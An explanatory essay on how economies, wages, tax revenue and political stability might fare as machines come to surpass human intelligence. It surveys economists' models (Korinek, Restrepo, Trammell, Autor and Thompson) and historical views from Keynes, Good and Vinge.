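# Economic and social stability during a transition to machines that surpass human intelligence

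## What the transition is and what stability would mean

The transition to machines that surpass human intelligence is the period in which machines go from doing some human work to being able to do most of it. In industrial societies, most households live on wages, and governments rely largely on taxes on wages. If machines can do the work better and more cheaply, both arrangements are in doubt. Economists, futurists, political theorists and AI companies disagree about how much of these arrangements would survive, and about whether a society could stay productive and peaceful without them.

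### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all, or nearly all, of the economically valuable work people do. Writers differ on whether this includes physical work. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek counts only thinking tasks, and separately assumes that robots will be able to do any physical job soon afterwards. If robots take longer, electricians and care workers would stay in demand until robots can do their jobs.

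Superintelligence is AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at most thinking tasks. Full automation means that machines can do every task production requires, including physical ones. Neither implies the other. People would still have to lay bricks if there were superintelligence but no good robots. A fully automated economy could run on machines that are no better than an ordinary worker at each job.

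The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets such as land, buildings, machines and company shares.

Much of the dispute depends on the distinction between complements and substitutes. Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Hammers complement carpenters' hands, because giving hammers to carpenters who have none raises what each can earn. A machine that drives nails by itself is a substitute for those hands. Horses have faced both kinds of technology. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) reports an economist's remark that the stirrup and the railway increased the number of horses and the car reduced it. Trains took over long journeys from horses, yet the number of horses still rose,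 so losing some tasks to a machine does not by itself make a worker redundant.

Korinek expresses the distinction in three production functions, formulas that relate output Y to inputs. Before the Industrial Revolution, Y = A·F(T, L), where A is the level of technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was fixed, and people multiplied until an extra worker produced only about enough to live on. In the industrial age, Y = A·F(K, L). Capital K (machines and buildings) can be reproduced but labour grows slowly, so labour became the input that limited growth. Wages rose about twentyfold, in step with output. With AGI and capable robots, Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is the stock of machines that can replace workers, including both robots and compute (the computing capacity AI runs on). Adding M to L means that a unit of M does whatever a unit of L does, so a worker can earn no more than it costs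 to have a machine do the same work.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the wage and the labour share, which people often confuse. Let A stay at 1 and let output be the square root of K × (L + M). With K = 100, L = 100 and no machines, output is 100, and if each worker earns what one more worker would add, workers receive half of it. Add 300 units of M, and output doubles to 200, the wage halves, and the workers' share drops to 12.5 per cent. If K then grows fourfold, output reaches 400 and the wage returns to its old level, but the workers' share stays at 12.5 per cent. Korinek expects wages to fall as machines accumulate. In this simplified version, that happens only if M grows faster than the rest of the capital stock and better technology does not make up the difference, so the fall in the labour share is the more robust prediction.

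### What households and governments get from wages

The easiest way to see the dependence on wages is to follow one salary. Each year the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, breaks down the cost of employing a single worker with no children on average pay. The figures below come from the OECD's *Overview* of wage taxes in 2025. The official figures don't put a price on bargaining power, but it should also be counted.

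| Out of each 100 of labour cost | OECD average | United States | What the household gets | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | 64.9 | 70.0 | Rent, food, savings | Sales taxes on the spending |
| Income tax | 13.4 | 15.4 | Public services | General revenue |
| Employee's social contributions | 8.1 | 7.1 | A claim on a pension or benefits | Money for today's pensioners and claimants |
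| Employer's contributions and payroll tax | 13.5 | 7.5 | A further claim of the same kind | More of the same money |
| Bargaining power | – | – | The option to quit or strike | A reason to keep workers healthy and educated |

Economic leverage is the bargaining power people have because others need their work, taxes or cooperation. People can have an income without it. A pensioner has money and a vote but cannot go on strike, and a population living on state payments would be in a similar position.

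Governments also depend on wages for much of their revenue. In the average OECD country, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social contributions brought in 25.5 per cent of tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7 per cent and corporate income tax 11.9 per cent. The United States relies more on taxes on individuals. According to Tax Foundation's *US Tax Revenue by Tax Type*, individual income taxes make up 39.9 per cent of its tax revenue, social insurance taxes 24 per cent and corporate income taxes 8.3 per cent. These figures overstate the share that comes from wages, since personal income tax also falls on capital income, self-employment and pensions, as a separate OECD (2025) analysis notes. But they also leave out consumption taxes, which raise close to a third of revenue in the average OECD country and which workers largely pay out of their wages. The dependence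 has grown recently. OECD (2025) found that revenue from personal income tax rose in 28 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024 as governments raised effective tax rates on labour.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, start from the fact that most European governments tax labour at a higher rate than capital, so a shift of income from wages to profits reduces tax revenue as a share of national income. If the two rates are τL and τK and the rest of the budget is fixed, each percentage point of national income that shifts from labour to capital widens the deficit by τL − τK of a point. At rates of, say, 35 and 20 per cent, a ten-point shift would cost the government 1.5 per cent of national income every year. Tax revenue can still grow during such a shift, but more slowly than the economy.

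In their model of the European Union, moderate automation raises output by 12 per cent and the deficit by nearly 1 per cent of value added (roughly, national income), provided public services keep up with demand. If governments instead freeze services in real terms, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 per cent. The model keeps the whole workforce employed, so its estimates apply to the mild end of the transition.

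### Four tests of stability

People who argue about whether society would remain "stable" often mean different things by it. There are four things worth testing separately:

- Output keeps flowing. Food, power and medicine still reach people while firms and occupations disappear, and customers have the money to buy what the machines make.
- Everyone has a secure income. "Secure" matters as much as "income" here, because a payment that the next government can cancel is a weak replacement for a wage.
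- Political rights and public order hold. Both halves count. A police state can be very orderly.
- People may live differently. Someone who wants to do without AI, or without most digital technology, can do so at a price an ordinary person can bear.

A society can pass some of these tests and fail others. An oil-rich monarchy can keep its shops full and pay its citizens well without letting them choose a government. A democracy could guarantee everyone an income but deliver it only through a phone app, which would exclude anyone who refuses to use a phone. The tests can also conflict. Rapid growth would make generous incomes easier to fund but give voters and courts less time to adjust. Korinek seems right to treat social and political stability as a policy challenge separate from income distribution.

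### Two senses of "digital life"

In everyday use, "digital life" means depending on devices, digital identity and AI services, such as banking through an app, proving one's identity with a phone or dealing with a chatbot at the tax office. In futurist writing, it means technology that alters the person, through brain implants and other augmentation or through mind uploading, the hypothetical creation of a working copy of a human mind that runs on a computer.

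Digital refusal, the choice to live without some or all of these technologies, covers very different cases. A person who refuses a smartphone today loses convenience and sometimes access to a service, while someone who refused augmentation after others had accepted it might be unable to compete with them at anything that required thought.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) placed both senses on a single continuum. He called any improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on "intelligence amplification", so a scientist with a good workstation already qualified. His list of promising projects included network access away from a desk, which smartphones now provide. The continuum ended with an interface so intimate that its user would count as superhumanly intelligent. If Vinge was right, the technology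 has no natural stopping point, and a person who accepts the phone but refuses the implant has to decide where to stop.

### How the question arose

John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, wrote early in the Depression about "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, barring major wars and large population growth. People would share the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. He dreaded the leisure this would bring. He thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed to use their leisure well, and wondered whether everyone else was heading for a "nervous breakdown".

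He had little to say about who would own the machines. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that this was his mistake, because working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off took most of the productivity gains that followed.

The next landmark was entirely about distribution. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson to warn of "unprecedented economic and social disorder". In an accompanying memorandum, the committee argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines would soon produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour. It reasoned that Americans gained the right to consume mainly through their jobs, so people without jobs could not buy, factories stood idle, and more people lost their jobs. In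 its view, the "income-through-jobs link" now held back production. The committee rejected proposals to slow the technology down and asked for an adequate income for every person as a matter of right. The White House replied two weeks later, thanking the committee and mentioning the War on Poverty.

The memorandum's forecast was wrong. It was based on three years of fast productivity growth and an unemployment rate stuck at 5.5 per cent or above, but by 1966 US unemployment was below 4 per cent. Its reasoning about what follows if jobs stop distributing income does not depend on when that happens, and later writers have mostly made the same argument about more capable machines.

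In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to design cheap robots that would put people out of work, and thought the machines would need to offer political and economic advice to make up for the trouble they caused. His guess at the date was 1978. A note by Oliver Selfridge, on the page after Good's essay, proposes paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make,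 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. This changes the economic problem because earlier automation left people the work of inventing the next machine and the next industry, and Good's machine would do that too.

Vinge adopted Good's argument and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected one early symptom to be the automation of higher and higher-level jobs, which would leave productive work to a shrinking elite. He called this "true" technological unemployment, which earlier forecasters had predicted too soon. He did not think governments could prevent superhuman intelligence, since a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He also repeated a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler, writing about nanotechnology, that governments with that much power might decide they no longer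 needed citizens.

The phrase "economic singularity" narrows Vinge's event to the labour market. David Wood's *Disbelieve?* (dw2 blog, 2024) credits it to the futurist Calum Chace. The phrase refers to the change from a time when most people expect to earn money through paid work to a time when most cannot earn enough from it. Because the definition depends on earnings, the event could come before AGI if wages fell far enough, or well after it if law and taste kept people in work that machines could do.

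### Six views

Some economists expect people to keep finding paid work. Others expect the owners of capital to receive almost all income. A third camp, whose best-known members are Robin Hanson and Hans Moravec, trusts fast growth and secure property to support people through the transition. Their opponents include writers who think that people who are not needed will lose political power, writers who want the change slowed or steered, and writers who care most that people stay free to refuse digital life. The camps overlap, and someone who expects capital to take nearly everything may favour slowing down for that reason. They disagree about whether machines will continue to complement some human work, how quickly that could end, and whether production and spending would hold up in the meantime. They also disagree about whether governments could tax and share what the machines earn, whether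 people could keep their rights after losing bargaining power, whether people could live well without jobs, whether any country can slow down alone, and what people would give up by refusing digital life.

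## The view that people will keep finding paid work

Economists who expect paid work to survive can point out that it has lasted through the past two centuries. In the 18th century, 80 to 90 per cent of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2 per cent do. Yet Benjamin Jones (2026) estimates in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that real income per American worker is about 25 times its late 18th-century level. Workers also still receive about two-thirds of national income.

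The fact that people found work after past automation is weak evidence about machines that can do nearly everything, so the case for continued paid work depends on why they found it. New tasks appeared as machines took over old ones, and spending moved to goods and services that machines did not make cheaper. Some customers wanted to deal with a person, and organisations were slow to change. If all this continues, wages could remain the main income of most households long after machines have taken over most of today's tasks.

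### New work and the value of expertise

The economists Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They argue that new work pays well because it requires knowledge that few people have yet, as flying did when aircraft were new. They reject the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy".

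But the people who lose old work seldom get the new work. After factories wiped out skilled trades such as handloom weaving, working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising. A more basic worry is that a new task is safe for people only if machines can't learn it just as fast. Earlier computers followed rules that programmers wrote down, so people kept the tasks they could do but not explain. Modern AI learns from examples, and Autor and Thompson accept that this has arguably removed that barrier. In chess, teams of a human and a computer beat computers alone for a few years, until the human no longer helped.

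Autor and Thompson also explain why automation raises some wages and lowers others. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine record-keeping. Accounting software took over the filing and simple arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 per cent and their employment fell 32 per cent. Scanners and stock systems took over the hard part of inventory clerks' work, tracking and pricing, and left counting and shelving. Many more people could do that, so employment rose 175 per cent and wages fell 13 per cent.

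To test the idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, they scored each task by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent, while employment tended to fall. Losing tasks of any difficulty tended to lower both wages and employment. By this logic, a coding assistant helps senior engineers, because it removes their routine work, and hurts juniors, for whom writing basic code was the skilled part of the job.

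All of this assumes that there will still be work for people to do. In one future that Autor and Thompson describe, there is, because new kinds of work appear that nobody can imagine now. In their other scenario, human labour loses its scarcity value. Beachfront property and social esteem would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell in exchange for them. They call a complete loss of value extreme, but think a steep fall in labour's share of income within a decade or two could cause a political crisis while people still have jobs.

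### Why workers might want AI to be far better than they are

The Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, is the tendency for spending to shift towards things that machines don't make cheaper. Jones illustrates it with corn. Farm machinery has cut the farm-gate price to about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs around $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, storage, packaging and shop work, which still take a lot of labour. Computers are everywhere, yet business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 per cent of GDP, because each calculation costs almost nothing.

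Jones concludes that if AI is going to take over a job, workers should hope it is far better at the job than they are. Suppose households spend $100 a week on office services and $100 on care, all of which goes to workers. If AI takes over the office work and the price falls to $90, households save $10. Even if they spend all of that on extra care, workers get $110 and the owners of the AI get $90. If the office work instead costs $1, households can spend the $99 they save on extra care, and workers get $199. In an interview on KQED, Jones described mediocre AI as the nightmare scenario.

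This arithmetic could fail in several ways. A monopolist could keep charging $90 for a service that costs $1 to provide. Households might spend their savings on more machine services, and the office workers might be unable to become carers, at least not quickly or at a wage they could accept. Above all, the arithmetic depends on machines remaining unable to do care work. Jones thinks full automation is far off, but he agrees that it would leave workers with almost no share of income.

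### Paying for a person

People might keep doing care work because customers want them to. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. One of his examples is Starbucks. The technology to replace baristas has existed for years, but when Starbucks tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, it decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

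A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of it. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described a doctor who leaves every task to machines except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient. The doctor's job belongs to the sector if patients will pay extra for a doctor to do those two things.

Imas expects the sector to grow because people want different things as they get richer. He cites an estimate by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75 per cent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, with changes in relative prices accounting for the rest. He also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Offering only one copy of a print instead of many added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work, but only 21 per cent to that of AI-generated work.

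The preference for people doesn't even have to be strong. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell supposes that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, and people can live well without human services. But K can grow without limit, while there is at most one worker per person. Prices depend on what one more unit is worth, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human services. If L stays at 1, human services take 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing.

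Trammell doubts that the real economy will go this way, mainly because inventors keep creating new machine-made things that people want. He told Patel that someone in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people would one day have all the yurts, yoghurt and horses they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. But arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP today. Services performed by people also take up the customer's time. Trammell thinks rich people who prefer a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if it were free.

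Imas answers that performers are the wrong comparison. He points to education, care, hospitality and similar services, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. But most of those workers have never had to compete with a machine that could do the whole job, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A parent who sends a child to a human teacher today has not turned down an equally good artificial one. Imas himself says that settling the question would take data on how much extra customers would pay to keep a person in each job, and that no such data exist. His claim is also narrower than the view it is often used to support, because he argues only that labour's share of income will remain substantial and allows that it may fall.

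### Slow adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published earlier by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor placed AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

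Slow adoption mostly affects when wages might change. It supports Autor and Thompson's confidence that most adults in 2030 will work for a living, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050, and slow adoption gives little reason to be more certain. Kapoor and colleagues would like to find faster ways of testing drugs, and such reforms would shorten the delay that protects existing jobs.

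A slow change can also hurt workers. American telephone companies took from about 1920 to 1940 to automate operators' work, although the technology already existed. Imas told Patel that the operators found other work, but at lower pay.

### Comparative advantage

So far, people have kept some tasks because machines can't do them, or because customers or organisations prefer a person. Noah Smith goes further in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his economics blog, Noahpinion, arguing that people could have well-paid work even if machines were better at everything. His argument depends on comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, meaning that you give up less of other things to do it.

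Take a machine that is 100 times better than a person at design and 4 times better at care:

| | Designs per hour | Units of care per hour | Designs given up for each unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Compute is limited, so suppose there are only 100 machine-hours and 100 hours of human work a day, and people want 100 units of care. If the machines do everything, care takes 25 machine-hours and the other 75 produce 7,500 designs. If people provide the care, the machines can spend all 100 hours on designs and produce 10,000. People are therefore worth hiring for care because this yields 2,500 more designs a day, even though the machines are four times as productive at care.

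If a design sells for $1, an hour of machine time earns $100 in design, so nobody will rent the machine out for care for less than that. The machine would produce four units of care in that hour, so machine-made care costs $25 a unit. A person who provides one unit an hour can therefore earn up to $25 an hour. The wage will be close to that if people want more care than human carers can supply. If there are more carers than needed, competition among them could push the wage as low as the $1 an hour that a person can earn from design.

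Now suppose that compute becomes far more plentiful, and so many designs come onto the market that the price falls to 4 cents each. An hour of machine time then earns $4, a unit of machine-made care costs $1, and no carer can earn more than $1 an hour. The figures in the table have not changed. A machine still makes 25 fewer designs for each unit of care it provides, and a person is still the better choice for care at that wage. Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but the price of compute limits what the job pays. If food and a room cost $20 a day, the carer cannot live on $1 an hour.

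Smith replies that as AI becomes more abundant, society gets richer and finds more valuable things for AI to do, so an hour of machine time need not become cheap. There is some evidence for this. Patel points out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips have appeared since. If that continues, the price of design in the example would matter less, because machines would be used for more valuable work. It is an empirical question whether valuable uses will always grow faster than the supply of compute, and Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible.

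His argument and Jones's differ on whether cheap AI helps workers. As long as there are jobs that only people can do, cheap AI is good for workers, because it leaves customers with more money to spend on that work. Once machines can do every job, a lower price makes AI a stronger competitor to workers.

Whether low pay would mean poverty depends on what else gets cheaper. Jones thinks people might live quite well even under full automation, because a shoemaker who earned less for each pair would also pay less for everything else. But data centres compete with food and housing for land and energy, and Smith regards this competition as the real danger. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars offered a more profitable use for the urban land and human effort that horses required. Smith favours laws to stop AI from using too much of the land and energy that people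 need.

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett puts the chance of wages falling that far at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, though he says these are guesses. His definition of AGI includes the ability to do physical tasks. In an economy without AGI, starvation puts a floor under wages by reducing the number of workers. That floor disappears if machines can replace everyone, and running a machine could cost much less than feeding a person. Even if Barnett's odds are wrong, trade can benefit both sides and still leave one side with too little to live on.

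### What would be left under AGI

The economist Daniel Susskind thinks some paid work would remain even if machines could do every economically useful task, including physical ones, more productively than people. One reason he gives is comparative advantage. But he says no economic law guarantees that this work would be plentiful or well paid, and in some of his models wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks.

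His other reasons concern how a task is done as well as the result. People may prefer a human process because they find beauty in it, because they admire achievement, or because they want someone to feel what they feel. The first two reasons explain why people still play chess even though computers are better at it. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, once wondered whether anyone would still play after a machine became the best player in the world, but the game is now more popular than it has been for decades. On empathy, Susskind distinguishes understanding another person's emotions, which AI often does better than people, from feeling them, where he sees no progress. A dying patient, for example, may want the company of someone who can also suffer.

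He also sees moral limits to automation. Many people believe that a human should be the one to sentence a criminal or decide to fire a weapon, however good the machine. Many also believe that people should be the ones to align AGI with human values.

Susskind doubts that either kind of limit is secure. Almost everyone would accept a machine as their doctor if it were enough better than a human, and people might come to like art because a machine made it. Moral objections that rest partly on results, such as the claim that human judges explain their decisions better, no longer hold once machines get better results. The only objection left would be the belief that a human should do the task whatever the outcome, and Susskind expects AGI to test even that.

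The jobs that survive this way may also be too few to support a population. Chess has millions of followers, but very few players make a living from it. Trammell allows that the whole economy could follow this pattern, with a few star entertainers keeping labour's share of income from vanishing while everyone else's wages shrank towards zero as a share of GDP.

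## The view that owners of capital will receive almost all income

Several economists expect that, under full automation, almost all income would go to the owners of the machines. Labour's share might stay above zero only because of a few star entertainers. This claim is about shares, and a small share could still be a large amount. If the economy grew to 200 times its present size, 1 per cent of it would be about three times what workers earn now in total. Whether wages would rise or fall, and how many people would own some of the machines, are separate questions.

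### A race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures takes almost no compute, while walking over rough ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. In the paper's model, machines can at any moment do every task below a certain level of complexity and none above it, and that level rises as computing improves.

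Dividing work this finely weakens the hope that new kinds of work will keep people employed. Prompt engineering was a new job made up of old tasks: deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and trying again. Machines that can do the small tasks can also do new jobs that combine them.

The tasks are complements, so when machines take over some of them, the others become more valuable and wages rise. But workers also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Let K be the amount of capital, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour stays scarce, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital, only as long as

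K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital per worker, the human-only tasks can employ every worker until Φ, the share of tasks that machines can do, reaches 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that point, the surplus workers have to do the same tasks as machines for the same pay, and competition pulls everyone else's wage down to that level. Wages can therefore collapse while about 9 per cent of tasks still need a person.

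The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to one of their examples, in which the tasks are strong complements and capital stays at ten units per worker. Output and the wage both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
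| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation appears to benefit workers greatly for most of the transition, but they then lose about 85 per cent of their pay while machines take over another 8 per cent of tasks.

Investment can prevent the collapse, because more capital per worker makes labour scarce again. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If some tasks always remain beyond machines, the effect on wages depends on how quickly the set of those tasks shrinks. Below 9 per cent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow forever, but more slowly than output, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. (In the paper's proposition, labour's share goes to one in this range, but the growth rates it gives imply zero.) Above 18 per cent, wages fall to the return on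 capital and stay there. If instead human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse however much people save.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. In the one most like the past century, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages nearly keep up. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before full automation. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last case, machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse there too, then start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

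Changing the model's assumptions can make the outcome for wages better or worse. If a fixed resource such as minerals receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the mildest case, because the shortage of minerals holds back investment. If machines also automate research, better technology can raise wages without limit even as labour's share of income shrinks. Korinek and Suh find both effects plausible but have no model that combines them. Societies could also keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. A government that held back automation to get the fastest wage growth would eventually give up almost all the output the economy could have produced.

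The model is better evidence about when wages might fall than about how far they might fall. It assumes that one unit of capital does exactly as much as one worker in every task that machines can do, and this assumption determines the wage after the collapse. If matching a worker took much more capital, the wage would settle higher.

### Why pay would depend on the price of compute

The economist Restrepo (2025) assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that AGI can do all valuable work, including physical work, and that compute keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, doing science and keeping order, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which he suggests might include hospitality, crafts, customer support, the courts and academic economics.

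Restrepo argues that machines will eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people produced energy while machines did everything else, energy would become scarce, because compute would keep growing and the number of people would not. The shortage would hold back the whole economy and raise the price of energy until another unit was worth more than the compute needed to produce it. Firms would then start using machines to produce energy.

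This is consistent with comparative advantage, which Smith relies on when he argues that people could keep well-paid jobs. Comparative advantage does not require both trading partners to specialise. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then determine their prices. Machines are in the position of the large country in Restrepo's model.

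Once machines do all the bottleneck work, a worker is worth the compute that he or she saves. Leaving aside supplementary work that only people do, which adds a limited amount, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the machines' compute, H is the compute needed to replicate everything the workers do, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Workers and machines now simply add up, as L and M do in Korinek's formula. If A is 1, Q is 900 and H is 100, workers receive 100 out of 1,000. If Q doubles, output rises to 1,900 and workers still receive 100.

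The cost of replacing workers with machines also limits pay in supplementary work. Restaurants might keep human waiters for centuries, but only at wages below the cost of replacing them. So even if Imas is right that many jobs in hospitality and care will survive, their pay may not grow as fast as the economy.

Imas might answer that no amount of compute can replace a person whom customers want for being human. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a vastly better artificial doctor because it lacked that touch. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of athletes, whose human struggle is a large part of what spectators pay for. Medicine favours Restrepo's argument because patients mostly want the result. Athletes may be impossible to replace,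 in which case no replacement cost would limit their pay, but sport, like chess, supports few people.

### A ceiling on labour's share

Restrepo's formula implies that labour's share of income cannot exceed H/(Q + H). He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people's brains perform a total of 8 × 10^25 operations per second. Based on a 2023 estimate, he puts the peak for all the world's computers at 10^21, which is 80,000 times less.

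| Machine compute, operations per second | Ceiling on labour's share if a brain does 10^16 | Ceiling if a brain does 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 50% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.008% | 0.8% |

At the lower estimate of the brain's compute, the ceiling on labour's share is one half when machines' compute matches people's, and it falls below 1 per cent after a further 125-fold increase. At the higher estimate, the same decline happens later. Restrepo also cites a long-run limit of 10^54 on machines' compute, at which labour's share would be negligible on any of these estimates.

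The ceiling applies only after machines have taken over all bottleneck work, so it is a poor guide to labour's share today. It also depends on how much compute a machine needs to do a job, which could differ greatly from what a brain uses. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. If much human work is like arithmetic in this way, the ceiling will fall sooner than the table indicates, although workers would move towards the jobs that take machines the most compute.

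Compute might also stop growing before it reaches this point. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits.

### Falling shares and rising wages

Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher with AGI than they were before it. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as before. In a competitive economy workers go where they produce most, so they must be earning at least that much in the economy with AGI.

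This promise is weaker than it sounds because Restrepo compares workers' income with what they would earn in an economy with no machines that can replace them. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages fall from 6.7 to 1, but workers also earned 1 before machines could do anything, so the promise would hold even then. Work today is already partly automated, and Thompson and colleagues consider it unclear whether going from there to full automation would help workers. The promise also applies to workers as a group, so some could lose badly while others gained.

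Land is also a problem for the argument, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo answers that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, but that would do little for a worker who rents and has no income from land.

How smoothly wages change depends on what limits automation. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the compute, Restrepo expects them to do it gradually as compute becomes cheaper. If they have plenty of compute but need a technical advance, they can automate the job as soon as the advance comes. Workers who lose their last protected task this way also lose the extra pay that came from their scarcity.

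Even before full automation, labour's share of income and wages can move in opposite directions. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace one input with another. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity between workers and AI passes 1, but lowers wages only once it passes about 3. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) applies a similar idea to the United States, where official data show that labour's share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. It estimates that a further fall caused by automation would raise average wages, though wages in some sectors could drop and inequality would grow.

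Average pay per job can also hold steady or rise while total labour income shrinks because there are fewer jobs, as Edhan and Hellman (2026) show in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*.

### Who would own the capital

Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that owns everything, so it cannot show what happens to people who live on wages and own nothing. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask who would get the income from capital.

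This view starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a major war interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, so their wealth grows faster.

Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, because capital and labour were complements. When the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and workers earned more, which limited inequality from this source. They compare capital owners to people who own wells in a desert. One owner who digs another well gets richer, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that the benefit goes to everyone else.

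Most of the evidence supports Trammell and Patel. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Piketty's main counterexample was Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when capital was unusually scarce but its share of income dipped. Trammell and Patel suggest that heavy regulation of capital at the time might explain the dip.

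But this is weak evidence of what would happen once machines no longer need workers. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Patel's interview with Imas and Trammell, points out that every product still requires human labour somewhere in its supply chain. Under full automation, owners could keep adding robots without running short of people to operate them. Returns would stay high, wages would no longer rise to compensate, and Piketty's spiral could begin.

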